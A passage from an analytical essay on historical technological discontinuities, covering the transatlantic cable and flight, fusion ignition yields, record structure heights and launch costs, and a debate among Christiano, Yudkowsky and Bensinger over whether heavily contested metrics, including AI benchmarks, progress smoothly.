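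The first working cable, in 1858, barely met the second of these requirements. An insulated wire in seawater stores electric charge, so a sharp pulse sent from one end arrives at the other as a weak, drawn-out swell, and pulses sent too close together blur into each other. Operators had to confirm and repeat signals. Queen Victoria's 98-word message took 16 hours and President Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). The engineers disagreed about how signals travel along very long cables, and Korzekwa blames this for the cable's failure. One of them tried a higher voltage, which ruined the insulation after the cable had worked for only a few weeks and carried about 400 messages.

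A ship was faster than the cable for long messages. It took about nine days regardless of the message's length, while the cable took longer with every word. Grace puts the break-even point at roughly 1,400 words at the speed of the Queen's message, about six words an hour. It would have been more than 3,000 words at the speed of Buchanan's reply.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures how fast a 140-character message could cross the Atlantic, a length the researchers chose somewhat arbitrarily. The transatlantic cable could send a message of that length, about 25 words, in around four hours. Its effective speed was 455 knots, compared with 14 for a ship, which is a 32-fold jump. For a 1,400-word letter, there was no jump. The researchers had also expected a metric limited to the Atlantic to be more prone to breaks, because it excludes methods that work only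 on land, such as semaphore towers.

As with aircraft, a broader metric shows no jump. Data capacity multiplied by distance followed a smooth trend that starts in 1840 and covers the period of both cables. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) has a notice of uncorrected errors, which AI Impacts thinks probably don't affect its finding of no break.

The next attempt failed in 1865, when the cable snapped after the ship had laid 1,062 miles of it and the end was lost at sea. In 1866 the Great Eastern completed a cable that seems to have carried its first messages within a day of the ship reaching port. A 140-character message now took about three minutes, a further 78-fold gain. The new cable was about twice as heavy as the 1858 one, and a thicker conductor and thicker insulation both reduce the blurring of pulses, which probably explains part of the gain.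 The 1866 jump equals 1,335 years of progress at the previous rate, compared with 2,085 years for the first jump, because the 1858 cable had already made the trend much steeper.

The telegraph had entered the metric in 1858, so a simple entry requirement doesn't fully explain the 1866 jump. But once the first cable failed, better cables couldn't affect the Atlantic record until someone laid another complete cable. The first cable had also worked very badly. The record shows two breaks partly by luck. If the first cable had failed before carrying any messages, the 1866 cable would have produced a single jump of about 2,500-fold.

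### Whether it matters that people are waiting

Many people wanted these capabilities long before anyone achieved them. The *Daily Mail* offered a large cash prize for the first non-stop transatlantic flight. It suspended the prize during the First World War, and several teams prepared to compete once peace returned. Promoters led by Cyrus Field tried five times between 1857 and 1866 to lay an Atlantic cable, and New York celebrated the first success with a parade.

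Prizes, repeated failures and known demand are good evidence that people will use a capability as soon as it works. But they don't appear in the formula for the jump, and if anything they should make it smaller. An impatient competitor will cross the threshold with the first machine able to do so, before the rival technology has built up a longer lead. In the example of ships and aircraft, entering a year earlier reduces the jump by almost nine years of progress. Alcock and Brown took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland, so they had little range to spare. The war may have enlarged the jump by delaying the attempt, but it also produced the bomber they flew, so it's hard to say what would have happened in peacetime.

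The first steam crossing of the Atlantic shows that a technology can pass a threshold without any jump. Steamships, like aircraft, had to carry enough fuel to be useful on an ocean voyage, but the first to cross under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, so the speed record did not change. The aircraft that crossed in several hops was also slower than the record at the time. Steam increased speeds later. Korzekwa estimates that crossing speeds had doubled over about 300 years under sail, and then doubled in about 50 years under steam.

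All three transatlantic speed trends in AI Impacts' study had a large robust break, compared with 9 of the other 35 trends. That fits the threshold hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence than three independent cases would be, because the trends share much of their early data and the 1919 flight produced breaks in two of them. Finding out whether the pattern is common would require counting the entry requirements in the other trends, including requirements that a new technology met without setting a record.

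### Fusion ignition

Fusion is a test case from after the study. At the National Ignition Facility in California, 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, producing X-rays that crush a capsule of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The fusing nuclei release fast particles that heat the rest of the fuel. The reaction dies away unless these particles heat the fuel faster than it loses heat. Past that point, called ignition, the energy released climbs steeply. Laura Berzak Hopkins of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory described reaching ignition as the work of a whole generation of researchers, according to Qubit's *A Földön valaha látott legfényesebb röntgensugarakat sikerült előállítani egy amerikai fúziós kísérletben* (2026).

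The breakthrough in yield came in August 2021. Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion* reports a yield of 1.3 megajoules for that shot, compared with the previous record of 0.17. Laser Focus World's *LLNL's National Ignition Facility achieves 1.3 MJ fusion ignition* (2021) puts the yield at 25 times the 2018 record. TechSpot reports the December 2022 shot, and *Igniting the future*, from the Polish plasma research institute IFPiLM, lists the later ones.

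| Date of record | Fusion energy released (megajoules) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 0.05 | – |
| Early 2021 | 0.17 | 3.3 |
| 8 August 2021 | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| 5 December 2022 | 3.15 | 2.4 |
| 30 July 2023 | 3.88 | 1.2 |
| 12 February 2024 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| 7 April 2025 | 8.6 | 1.7 |

The last figure was still the record in late 2026, according to the Russian news report *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026).

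By AI Impacts' formula, the August 2021 shot was roughly 28 years ahead of a straight line through the two earlier records in the table, but only about five years ahead of an exponential. With so few earlier records, the discontinuity could hardly count as robust. The December 2022 shot is more famous because it was the first to release more energy than the lasers delivered to the target (3.15 megajoules from 2.05). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025) ranks it near the top of the laboratory's achievements. But it was only three or four years ahead of a straight line from 2018, and slightly behind an exponential.

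Fusion has a physical threshold, ignition, but an attempt doesn't have to reach it to count towards the record for energy released. Failed attempts still release some energy, so the record could rise before ignition was achieved. By contrast, an aircraft had to complete an Atlantic crossing to count towards the transatlantic speed record.

The physical threshold makes results very sensitive to small changes. IFPiLM lists three shots that each used 2.2 megajoules of laser energy and released 3.4, 5.2 and 4.1 megajoules. Researchers have also replaced a sharp-edged layer of tungsten in the capsule's shell with a gradual distribution, and obtained up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as in the closest comparable shot. One shot with the new capsule released 8.6 megajoules. This sensitivity can explain why the yield rose almost eightfold in August 2021, but the earlier records were rising too quickly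 for the jump to equal a century of progress.

The same trend also has several break-even points. The August 2021 shot released about five times the energy that the capsule absorbed. The December 2022 shot released more energy than the laser light delivered. No shot has released close to the total energy needed to run the lasers. A metric such as electricity supplied to the grid would have a true entry requirement, which laser fusion has not met. OKDiario's *California fires the world's largest energy laser at a target* reports that a power plant would need roughly 5 to 20 shots a second and a far more efficient system. Even then, fusion would cause a jump only if the first plants supplied a lot of electricity compared with existing sources, or supplied it far more cheaply, depending on the metric.

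### Forecasting from the rival trend

A forecaster who looks only at the record can't predict this kind of break, because the technology that will cause it isn't in the data. The forecaster has to find the rival technology, track it separately, estimate when it will meet the entry requirement, and compare its likely performance at that date with the likely record. Grace thinks someone watching rockets and aircraft could plausibly have predicted the missile jump this way.

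A forecaster in 1944 could have used altitude records to predict a large jump in the Atlantic speed record, though not its date. That year a V-2 rocket reached an altitude of about 175 kilometres. By the simple projectile formula, a rocket that can rise that high when fired straight up can travel twice as far across the ground, or about 350 kilometres. To cross 2,600 kilometres of the Atlantic, a rocket would need about 2.7 times the speed, and it would make the crossing at about 7,000 knots. The record was then 174 knots, so the first rocket crossing would bring a large jump unless aircraft became dozens of times faster first.

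For aircraft, the size of the jump was harder to separate from its date, because each year's delay made the jump larger. A forecaster in 1910 would have needed to predict both how soon aircraft could fly 1,600 miles and how fast they would be by then.

The forecast can fail if the version that meets the requirement is much worse than the best version that doesn't have to. Designers often give up one quality to gain another, so the relevant trend for the Atlantic was the speed of long-range aircraft, not racing aircraft. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 flew at 1,132 miles an hour, roughly twice the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing that AI Impacts lists for 1958. The 1858 Atlantic cable was also far slower than a good short-distance telegraph.

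A rival can also stop improving before it reaches the threshold, or enter gradually through a partial solution, such as a flight with stops. The established technology may start improving faster. Money and accidents can also change when the break happens. The Atlantic had no working cable for eight years, mostly because investors had lost confidence, but the last year of delay was caused by a broken cable.

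Unlike the width of the Atlantic, the point at which a new ability becomes useful is often unknown. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an article from If Anyone Builds It, argues that this is a problem for forecasting AI, because people can often extend a steady line on a graph successfully but don't know what height on the line corresponds to the outcome they care about. Some technologies also have no useful trend to extend. Critical mass is a threshold too, but nobody could have tracked progress towards a fission bomb before the discovery of fission.

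## Metrics few people were trying to improve

Aircraft built up their lead over ships in public, where a forecaster could have followed it. A lead can also build up without anyone making a machine that demonstrates it. As engineers learn more and materials get stronger and cheaper, the best tower or gun that someone could build improves every year. If nobody pays for one, the record stays below the feasible frontier, which is the best value that existing knowledge and materials would allow. When someone wants the extra performance, a single project can then close the gap at once.

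### How a gap turns into years

Suppose that the frontier for some metric rises by 5% a year, but the record rises by only 1% a year because few people care about it. They start out equal. After 50 years the gap between them is

frontier ÷ record = (1.05 ÷ 1.01)^50 ≈ 7

If someone now builds to the frontier, the record jumps sevenfold. At 1% a year that gain would have taken

ln 7 ÷ ln 1.01 ≈ 195 years

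Each year of neglect added about 3.9 years to the size of the eventual break, and nobody invented anything in the year it happened. Even a project that reached only half the frontier value would be about 125 years ahead of the trend.

The result depends heavily on how fast the record was rising. If it had risen by 0.5% a year instead of 1%, the gap would be about ninefold rather than sevenfold, but closing it would equal about 440 years of progress at that rate.

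The arithmetic is the same as for aircraft overtaking ships, but later progress should be different. Aircraft kept improving after they entered the Atlantic record. Once a project closes the gap between the record and what is technically possible, the record can rise only as fast as the technology improves, and it may not rise at all if the builder wanted something unusual. The Great Eastern fits this pattern, since by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about 40 years.

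The main difficulty with the model is that nobody records the frontier, the best performance possible at a given time. If the only evidence for a gap between the frontier and actual performance is that someone later closed it, the explanation is circular. It needs separate evidence that the improvement had been possible for some time, such as an earlier example that was just as good.

### The Paris Gun

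In 1918 the German army shelled Paris from about 75 miles (120 kilometres) away with the Paris Gun, which set an altitude record as a by-product of its range. Without air resistance, a shell fired at 45 degrees rises to a height of a quarter of its range, so a gun that can just reach 120 kilometres sends its shells about 30 kilometres up. The Paris Gun fired more steeply, and its shells reached 42.3 kilometres.

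The gun was a poor weapon. Its shells carried little explosive, its barrel wore out quickly, and it was only accurate enough to hit a target the size of a city. Its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Grace doesn't claim to know why it shot so high, but suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time and that nobody had thought it worth the sacrifices. If so, there was a gap between the record and the frontier, though she gives no evidence that gunmakers could have built it much earlier.

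The size of the jump is also in doubt. The 17-kilometre record used to calculate the 227-year figure apparently belonged to Max, a German naval gun of 1914. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) lists Max as an earlier military record.

Even 17 kilometres is probably too low. Before the war, weather observers in many countries regularly sent up instruments under small hydrogen balloons. A photograph caption from NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, says that balloons launched at Avalon, California, in July 1913 reached 23.87 kilometres. *Twenty-Three Miles High* (1914), an item in New Zealand's King Country Chronicle, reports 30.4 kilometres from Huron, South Dakota, in 1910 and 37 kilometres from the observatory at Pavia in Italy. *Explorers of the Air*, another newspaper item, gives the same height for the Pavia flight (121,000 feet). The two newspaper items may well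 share a source, and neither is a scientific record.

The table recalculates the break for each possible earlier record. It uses a straight line from the 2.7 kilometres a hydrogen balloon reached in December 1783, a method that closely reproduces AI Impacts' figure. The calculation for Pavia assumes the flight took place in 1914.

| Earlier record | Height (kilometres) | Paris Gun as a multiple | Years ahead of trend |
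|---|---|---|---|
| Naval gun, 1914 | 17 | 2.5 | about 227 |
| Avalon balloon, 1913 | 23.87 | 1.8 | about 108 |
| Huron balloon, 1910 | 30.4 | 1.4 | about 47 |
| Pavia balloon, by 1914 | 37 | 1.14 | about 16 |

If either newspaper figure is right, the Paris Gun was at most a moderate discontinuity. The number of large robust events would then fall from ten to nine, and the number of trends with such a break would fall from 12 of 38 to 11. The gun would still hold a record among guns, having shot two and a half times as high as any had four years earlier, but that is a narrower metric.

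Altitude was also less neglected than it looks, because meteorologists cared about it even though few soldiers did. AI Impacts warns that its altitude data depend on its researchers thinking of what might have gone high. They nearly missed the metal pellets of 1957 because they hadn't thought to look for that kind of object. This is a general problem for the hypothesis, since people keep poor records of things they don't care about, and a missing data point makes the next known one look like a jump.

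### Pyramids, spires and towers

The height of structures provides better evidence, because a tall building still shows what was possible long after people stop building tall ones. According to Grace, the record took about 7,000 years to rise from 5 to 13 metres. The Pyramid of Djoser then reached 62.5 metres, and within about a century a run of five record-breaking pyramids had raised the record to 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. Builders' knowledge almost certainly improved during that time, so the record must have lagged behind what was feasible.

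The jump to the Pyramid of Djoser is harder to interpret. It was the earliest colossal stone structure in Egypt, so builders' abilities may have improved too. Grace is also puzzled by the previous record, a ziggurat listed at 13 metres that supported a temple apparently about as tall again. Doubling the old record to 26 metres would still leave Djoser well over a thousand years ahead of trend. It is unknown, though, whether earlier rulers could have built something similar but didn't want to.

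Unlike the pyramids, medieval churches give direct evidence of where the height frontier stood. Lincoln Cathedral overtook the tallest pyramid in 1311, at about 160 metres, and later lost its spire. Other tall spires were also damaged and never replaced, so by the 1700s the tallest structure standing was lower than some built centuries earlier. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* tracks both the tallest freestanding structure at each date and the tallest ever. In the first series, St Nikolai in Hamburg was 224 years ahead of trend in 1874, at 147.3 metres, and Rouen Cathedral was 307 years ahead in 1876, at 151 metres.

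Rouen and St Nikolai were both lower than Lincoln's spire had been more than five centuries earlier, so a record can "advance" by hundreds of years without any new ability. Rouen beat St Nikolai by less than four metres, and neither break was robust.

The Washington Monument, completed in 1884 at 169.3 metres, was 106 years ahead of the trend in the height of the tallest structure ever built. Work started in 1848, but as Ott recounts for History.com, money troubles and the Civil War left it part-finished for more than 20 years. The date of this record depended far more on funds and politics than on engineering.

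Five years later the Eiffel Tower reached 300 metres. It was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure standing at the time. The second trend had been rising much faster because it includes the lower records that followed the loss of the medieval spires. The 54-year figure seems more sensible. Korzekwa thinks that in many of the advances in structure height and ship size, the materials and methods already existed and someone had the money and the desire to build.

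Two office buildings, the Singer Building of 1908 and the Metropolitan Life Tower of 1909, were each more than 300 years ahead of the trend in building height. That metric excludes monuments and unoccupied towers, such as the Eiffel Tower, which was already much taller than either. Height itself therefore can't have been the obstacle, but a tall office building also had to be useful and worth its cost.

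By 1930 people were competing directly for height. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Walter Chrysler commissioned his New York skyscraper to be the tallest building in the world, and that work on the Empire State Building began before the Chrysler Building opened. The Empire State Building was about 62 metres taller, but that put it only 10 years ahead of the trend in building height, whereas a gain of 27 metres in 1909 had put a building 320 years ahead.

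Competition may have made the record smoother, but this comparison can't show that it did. The earlier jumps had made the trend steeper, so later gains of the same size equalled fewer years of progress at the trend rate. Height also continued to jump in the twenty-first century, despite decades of competition among developers to build the tallest building. The 828-metre Burj Khalifa was 90 years ahead of the trend in building height.

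### Features and performance

Neglect was already a natural explanation in the cases so far, so comparing all 38 trends is a fairer test. AI Impacts sorted the trends by what they measure. A feature, such as the size of a ship, is a useful characteristic that falls well short of the activity's purpose. A performance proxy, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day, roughly captures that purpose. The group also separated products, which people use, from technical measures of basic physical quantities, such as the intensity of light. The last column of the table covers everything else, including measures of whole industries, society, and overall value for money.

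| | Product features | Technical features | Product performance proxies | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends | 16 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| With any discontinuity | 13 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| With a large discontinuity | 11 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Discontinuities per trend | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

These counts include breaks that were not robust. The hypothesis predicts this pattern if builders usually put less effort into features than into the main purpose of what they make.

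Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If 20 of the 38 trends were marked at random as having a discontinuity, the 16 product features would get 13 or more of the marks about 0.3% of the time, a p-value of 0.003. For large discontinuities, where product features have 11 of the 15, the p-value is about 0.002.

The comparison closest to the hypothesis is between product and technical features combined and product performance proxies. Of the 24 features, 17 had a discontinuity, compared with 2 of the 6 proxies. A gap this large in that direction would occur by chance about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence. Large discontinuities occurred in 14 of the 24 features and none of the 6 proxies, with a p-value of about 0.013.

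All these numbers overstate the evidence. The test assumes each trend is independent, but the 38 trends come from only about 21 areas. Four of the product features are heights of structures, three are speeds across the Atlantic and two are sizes of warships. All nine had discontinuities, often from the same event. If we count each of these three families once, product features fall from 13 of 16 to 7 of 10, and the p-value for any discontinuity rises from 0.003 to about 0.05. Also merging the three measures of particle accelerators, none of which had a discontinuity, raises it to about 0.08.

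Grace also made this comparison, along with several others, after collecting the data. She lists eight kinds of trend or development that seemed more prone to breaks, including trends in the size of objects, developments after 1800 and anything involving the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel. Eight independent comparisons with no real effects would have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

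Ease of measurement could also explain some of the difference. As Grace points out, product features are relatively easy to measure, so a break in one is easier to find. Records of heights and ship sizes also go back centuries, so they cover more time in which a break could occur. The three trends in overall value had no discontinuities, but they were so hard to measure that the team may have missed some.

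Even a solid difference between features and performance proxies wouldn't settle whether effort matters, because "feature" is only a stand-in for low effort. Particle energy is a technical measure in the same broad class as light intensity, yet physicists built accelerators largely to increase it. Shipping lines competed for decades over the fastest Atlantic crossing, and the trend in crossing speed broke when aircraft arrived. Many laboratories were searching for better superconductors in 1987. Grace left the role of effort open, and testing it would require someone to estimate how much money and labour went into each metric before looking at which ones jumped.

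### The cost of reaching orbit

The cost of putting a kilogram into low orbit, which was not among the 38 trends, stagnated for decades. In 2018 dollars, the Saturn V Moon rocket, first flown in 1967, cost roughly $5,400 to $9,000 a kilogram, depending on whether the estimate covers only the rocket or the whole launch. No American or European rocket was cheaper per kilogram for more than 40 years. Some Russian and Ukrainian rockets sold for about the same price per kilogram in the 1990s, when wages there were very low.

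Few of the people involved had a strong reason to lower launch costs. Governments bought most launches, often under contracts that paid the manufacturer's costs plus a fee, so a cheaper rocket could reduce the manufacturer's revenue. Satellites often cost much more than their launches, and their owners cared more about reliability than price.

But launch cost had received some attention. NASA promoted the Space Shuttle in the 1970s as a cheap, reusable vehicle. It cost about $1.5 billion a flight for at most 27.5 tonnes of cargo, or about $54,500 a kilogram, partly because it needed so much work between flights. A well-funded attempt had raised launch costs instead of lowering them, so a forecaster in 2000 could reasonably have doubted that much cheaper launches were feasible.

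SpaceX, founded in 2002, had two reasons to cut costs. Elon Musk wanted to make travel to Mars affordable, and NASA's 2008 contract for cargo flights paid a fixed price, so the company could keep whatever it saved. Its Falcon 9 rocket burned kerosene and liquid oxygen, which rockets had used since the 1950s. NASA estimated in 2011 that developing the Falcon 9 by the agency's traditional methods would have cost about $4 billion, while SpaceX had spent about $300 million. This is good evidence of a gap between normal practice and what was feasible, at least in development costs.

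SpaceX closed the gap in launch prices over several years. The first Falcon 9, in 2010, had a list price of about $50 million and could lift 10.4 tonnes, which works out at about $4,800 a kilogram. Better engines and larger tanks lowered this to about $4,300 in 2013 and $2,700 by 2018. The last figure makes launches look cheaper than they were, because it divides the standard price by the payload of a rocket that uses all its fuel and can't land.

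Reusing boosters has lowered these prices less than people might expect. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster after an orbital launch in 2015 and first reflew one in 2017, and individual boosters have since flown more than 30 times. Yet the list price rose from $62 million in 2018 to about $70 million in 2025. A recoverable Falcon 9 can carry about 17.5 tonnes, so the 2025 price works out to about $4,000 a kilogram. In 2020, however, one of SpaceX's directors put the company's own cost at about $28 million a launch, which would be under $2,000 a kilogram.

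Whether any of this was a discontinuity depends on where the trend starts. Costs fell steeply in the first decade of spaceflight, so a curve drawn from 1957 puts the Falcon 9 decades behind the trend. A curve that starts with the Saturn V is almost flat until 2010, so the formula divides by a slope close to zero. The best price roughly halved in 50 years, with most of the fall spread over the last eight.

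At that rate of one halving in 50 years, launching on a new rocket in 2026 would have to cost customers about $620 a kilogram in 2018 dollars to be a century ahead of trend. SpaceX designed Starship to reuse both stages and carry at least 100 tonnes. With a 100-tonne load, that price comes to about $62 million a flight. Cutting SpaceX's own costs would not be enough to break the trend in prices, because a company with no close rival can keep most of the savings, as SpaceX appears to have done with the Falcon 9.

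## Heavily contested metrics

Before SpaceX, few people had a strong reason to make rockets cheaper, and the price of reaching orbit barely fell for 40 years. Chip makers, by contrast, have competed since the 1960s to fit more transistors on each chip. They spend billions on this, and a firm that falls a generation behind can lose its customers. One inventor in such a field is unlikely to find an easy improvement worth decades of progress, because somebody would probably have found it already.

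### The argument from competition

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended this view in the 2021 discussion in which Shah and Bensinger argued about new physics. He relied on two generalisations: making a technology much better usually takes a great deal of work, and larger rewards usually attract more people. He considers the first a strong empirical regularity and the second a slightly weaker one. So if a big improvement would be very valuable, many people will already be working towards it and will have made the easy improvements first. The remaining progress takes many small steps. The longer a crowd has searched an area, the more confident he is that nobody will do much better with a small idea.

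Shah tested the idea against Sempere's list of big breaks by asking how hard people had been working to improve each metric. Petroleum use soared after 1850, but nobody had been trying to maximise it, so he would rather know whether people's ability to heat their homes had jumped. Ford's factories sped up car production, but cars had only just become commercially viable. When the printing press arrived, scribes were spending about 25,000 person-years a year on some 50,000 manuscripts, but Shah presumed that very little of this went into finding better ways to copy. A large industry can therefore have metrics that hardly anyone is trying to improve. However, Shah accepted that rockets and aluminium both looked like breaks of the kind his view makes unlikely.

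Christiano also predicted that AI progress would become less jumpy as the field grows. Later measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, can test this prediction.

### Small teams and undiscovered facts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute where Bensinger worked, agreed that progress often takes a lot of work but denied that this makes it smooth. Progress would be smooth if a breakthrough cost $100 billion, several groups had already spent $10 billion each, and $10 billion bought a good share of the benefit. But some breakthroughs need only 20 people, or 200, and Yudkowsky thought that core research teams often don't scale well past about 50. In such cases, a rich field can't get the result early by hiring thousands more people, and the team that succeeds may have no close predecessors.

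Bensinger replied by pointing to "secrets", the investor Peter Thiel's word for important information that is undiscovered or known to few people. Competition can push a field to use the information it has, but even a perfectly efficient market doesn't have all of it. Andrew Wiles worked in secret for seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Bensinger argued that if physics had made nuclear weapons a similar project, a lone scientist could have built one, no matter how many firms were competing to make explosives.

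Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, worried that this reasoning would apply equally to many start-ups. They too claim that they will transform an industry, and their success depends on physical facts that outsiders don't know. Anyone who gives Bensinger's kind of jump more than a 5% chance should, it seems, give the start-ups similar odds. Thiel has been an excellent investor, yet Karnofsky doubted that any of the physical technology companies Thiel had backed had come close to achieving its grand plans. This is informal evidence that big secrets are rare, though SpaceX, which Thiel's fund backed in 2008, is at least one apparent counterexample.

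Both sides accept that undiscovered facts exist, but they disagree about how much one such fact is usually worth compared with a year of ordinary progress in a crowded field.

Yudkowsky also complained that he couldn't tell when the argument was supposed to apply. He compared it to a rule that a coin always lands heads on "Heady" occasions, where you decide whether an occasion is Heady partly by looking at the coin. The complaint is fair, because a defender can explain away any break by deciding afterwards that the metric wasn't really contested. In a conversation in the same series with Yudkowsky and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Christiano attributed the rapid progress at Go to "extremely little investment" beforehand. He asked whether neural networks would even show up as a jump in the strength of chess programs, where people had tried harder. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous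 progress around the development of AGI* raises a similar doubt about AlphaZero, a single system that learned several board games. AI Impacts hadn't checked whether anyone had been working on that ability.

In his exchange with Christiano that November, Yudkowsky said that EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games, seemed to contradict Christiano's view, because DeepMind had put substantial effort into the same problem. But substantial effort by one company doesn't make a metric contested, which here means that many well-funded groups are trying to improve it.

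### Trends that stayed smooth

AI Impacts found no robust break in any of the following metrics, all of which people were deliberately trying to improve.

| Metric | Period | Curve fitted | Largest lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the best chess program | 1984–2018 | Straight line | 4 years |
| Accelerator energy, in three versions | about 1930 onwards | Exponential | under 10 years |
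| Bandwidth times distance, all technologies | 1840–2015 | Double exponential | under 10 years |
| Bandwidth times distance, optical fibre | 1975–2000 | Exponential | under 10 years |
| Total transatlantic bandwidth | 1956–2018 | Exponential | under 10 years |
| Errors in the ImageNet contest | 2010–2012 | Three alternatives | 3 to 6 years |

The chess ratings come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which has programs play thousands of games against each other. Its list starts in 1984 with a program rated 1631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. The four-year lead came in 2008. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports that the association moved some programs to faster computers just as a much stronger version of the program Rybka appeared. Other rating lists had kept the same hardware and still recorded a big, though smaller, jump, so both the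 faster computers and the stronger software contributed.

The Swedish list uses standard hardware, so it leaves out special-purpose machines such as Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997. Heavy spending probably doesn't explain the list's smoothness either, because small firms and hobbyists wrote most of the programs. *A closer look at chess scalings* puts the "hardware overhang" in chess at about ten years, meaning that computers were fast enough for a given standard of play about that long before programmers knew how to reach it. Chess programming had many undiscovered facts, as Bensinger's argument requires, but programmers found them a few at a time.

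Governments paid for particle accelerators, and laboratories competed for the highest energy. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) tracks the particles' energy, the energy available when they collide, and their Lorentz factor, which measures how strongly relativity affects them. All three measures come from one chart of accelerators, so they count as a single smooth trend.

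The accelerator trend stayed smooth even though physicists changed their methods several times. In 1971 CERN began colliding two proton beams head-on instead of firing one at a stationary target. The collisions were equivalent to a beam of roughly 1,500 billion electronvolts hitting a stationary target, about 20 times the previous record of 76 billion. But this measure had been rising about tenfold every six years. At that rate a 20-fold gain would take just under eight years, and about four years had passed since the previous record.

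The result for telecommunications depends more on the choice of curve. Against an exponential trend, optical fibre was 27 years ahead in bandwidth times distance. AI Impacts preferred a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and found no break of even ten years. The double exponential fits the data better, but Shah had some sympathy for the criticism that using it amounts to finding a line on which progress looks smooth, and he would not have chosen it in advance.

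A better reason to doubt the 27-year break is that the data cover only the main types of system, not improvements within each type. The best coaxial cable of 1975 carried 274 megabits a second with about 1 kilometre between repeaters, the devices that boost a fading signal. The first commercial fibre system carried only 45 megabits a second, but over 10 kilometres. Multiplying speed by distance gives 274 for the cable and 450 for the fibre, a 1.6-fold gain, or about five years of growth at the coaxial era's 11% a year. Fibre came into use when it was only slightly better, as one would expect if many firms want the improvement and someone will adopt it as soon as it pays.

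Transatlantic bandwidth grew unusually fast between 1996 and 2001 and then stagnated for about 15 years. AI Impacts suspects that telecommunications firms overbuilt during the dot-com boom. Their spending changed the growth rate for a while but didn't put the record ten years ahead of the earlier trend.

The best entry in the ImageNet contest for photo-labeling programs had an error rate of 28.2% in 2010, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and about 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet reached 16.4% in 2012, while every other team was still above 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it three years ahead of trend if the error rate falls linearly, four if its logarithm does, and six if its reciprocal rises linearly. Two earlier contests are too few to show that the trend was smooth. AlexNet also gives Bensinger's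 side some support. It was a convolutional neural network, a type researchers had used since at least 1998, yet most of a competitive field had been working on other methods.

Computing power per dollar is the strongest candidate for a metric that is both heavily contested and smooth. It began to grow much faster around 1945, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones, and then improved steadily as engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits.

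### Why contested trends look smooth

Even if competition only sped up progress, contested metrics would have fewer large breaks, because the formula for the size of a break divides by the earlier rate of progress. The table shows how large a jump, beyond the progress expected since the last record, would put a new record 10 or 100 years ahead of an exponential trend.

| Metric | Earlier progress per year | Jump for 10 years | Jump for 100 years |
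|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive power per kilogram, before 1945 | 0.1% | 1.01-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Speed of Atlantic liners, before 1919 | 1.3% | 1.14-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Bandwidth times distance, coaxial era | 11% | 2.8-fold | 34,000-fold |
| Human genomes sequenced per dollar, 2001–07 | 53% | 71-fold | 3 billion billion-fold |

Fast-moving metrics will almost never have a large discontinuity, whether or not anyone competes over them, so the lack of one is hardly evidence for Christiano's argument. In DNA sequencing in 2007, a sudden jump equal to a century of progress at the earlier rate would have cut the cost of a genome from about $7 million to two trillionths of a dollar. It is fairer to compare how many times better each advance was than the previous best. Fibre was about 1.6 times as good as the best coaxial cable, and AlexNet divided the error rate by about the same factor, whereas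 the first non-stop flight quadrupled the Atlantic speed record and the first telegraph cable raised message speed 32-fold. By that standard the contested metrics still look smoother, but these are only a few cases, and CERN's collider is an exception.

The best evidence that people exhaust the easy gains comes from computer chips. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of transistors grew at about the same rate throughout. This fits Christiano's account well, because each step became harder and adding researchers made up for it.

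Chip makers also coordinated by publishing industry roadmaps, from the early 1990s until 2016, with target dates for each generation of chips. A chip factory needs lenses, chemicals and machines from many suppliers, all ready at the same time, so a firm trying to get two generations ahead would have had nobody to buy from. A shared schedule can therefore slow down leading firms as well as speed up lagging ones. But chips had improved steadily for decades before the first roadmap, so roadmaps can't be the main reason for the steady improvement.

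People also measure popular metrics more often. Chess has a new best rating every year, whereas AI Impacts had figures for book production only every 50 or 100 years. It found five breaks in the book production series, four of them large. When data points are a century apart, faster growth spread across that century can look like a single jump.

Smooth progress may also attract investment, rather than result from it. A company is more likely to build a factory costing billions if it can predict how good the next generation of chips will be. In that case, we would find heavy investment in smooth metrics even if investment did nothing to smooth them.

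### Technologies with many parts

A chip or a communications link has many parts, and this alone could make its progress smooth. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, model a technology as a set of components whose costs add up to the total cost. The components affect one another, so an engineer who changes one also changes the cost of others. Each attempt at improvement has three steps:

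1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for it and for the components it affects, d components in all.
3. Keep the new costs if they add up to less than the old ones, and otherwise discard them.

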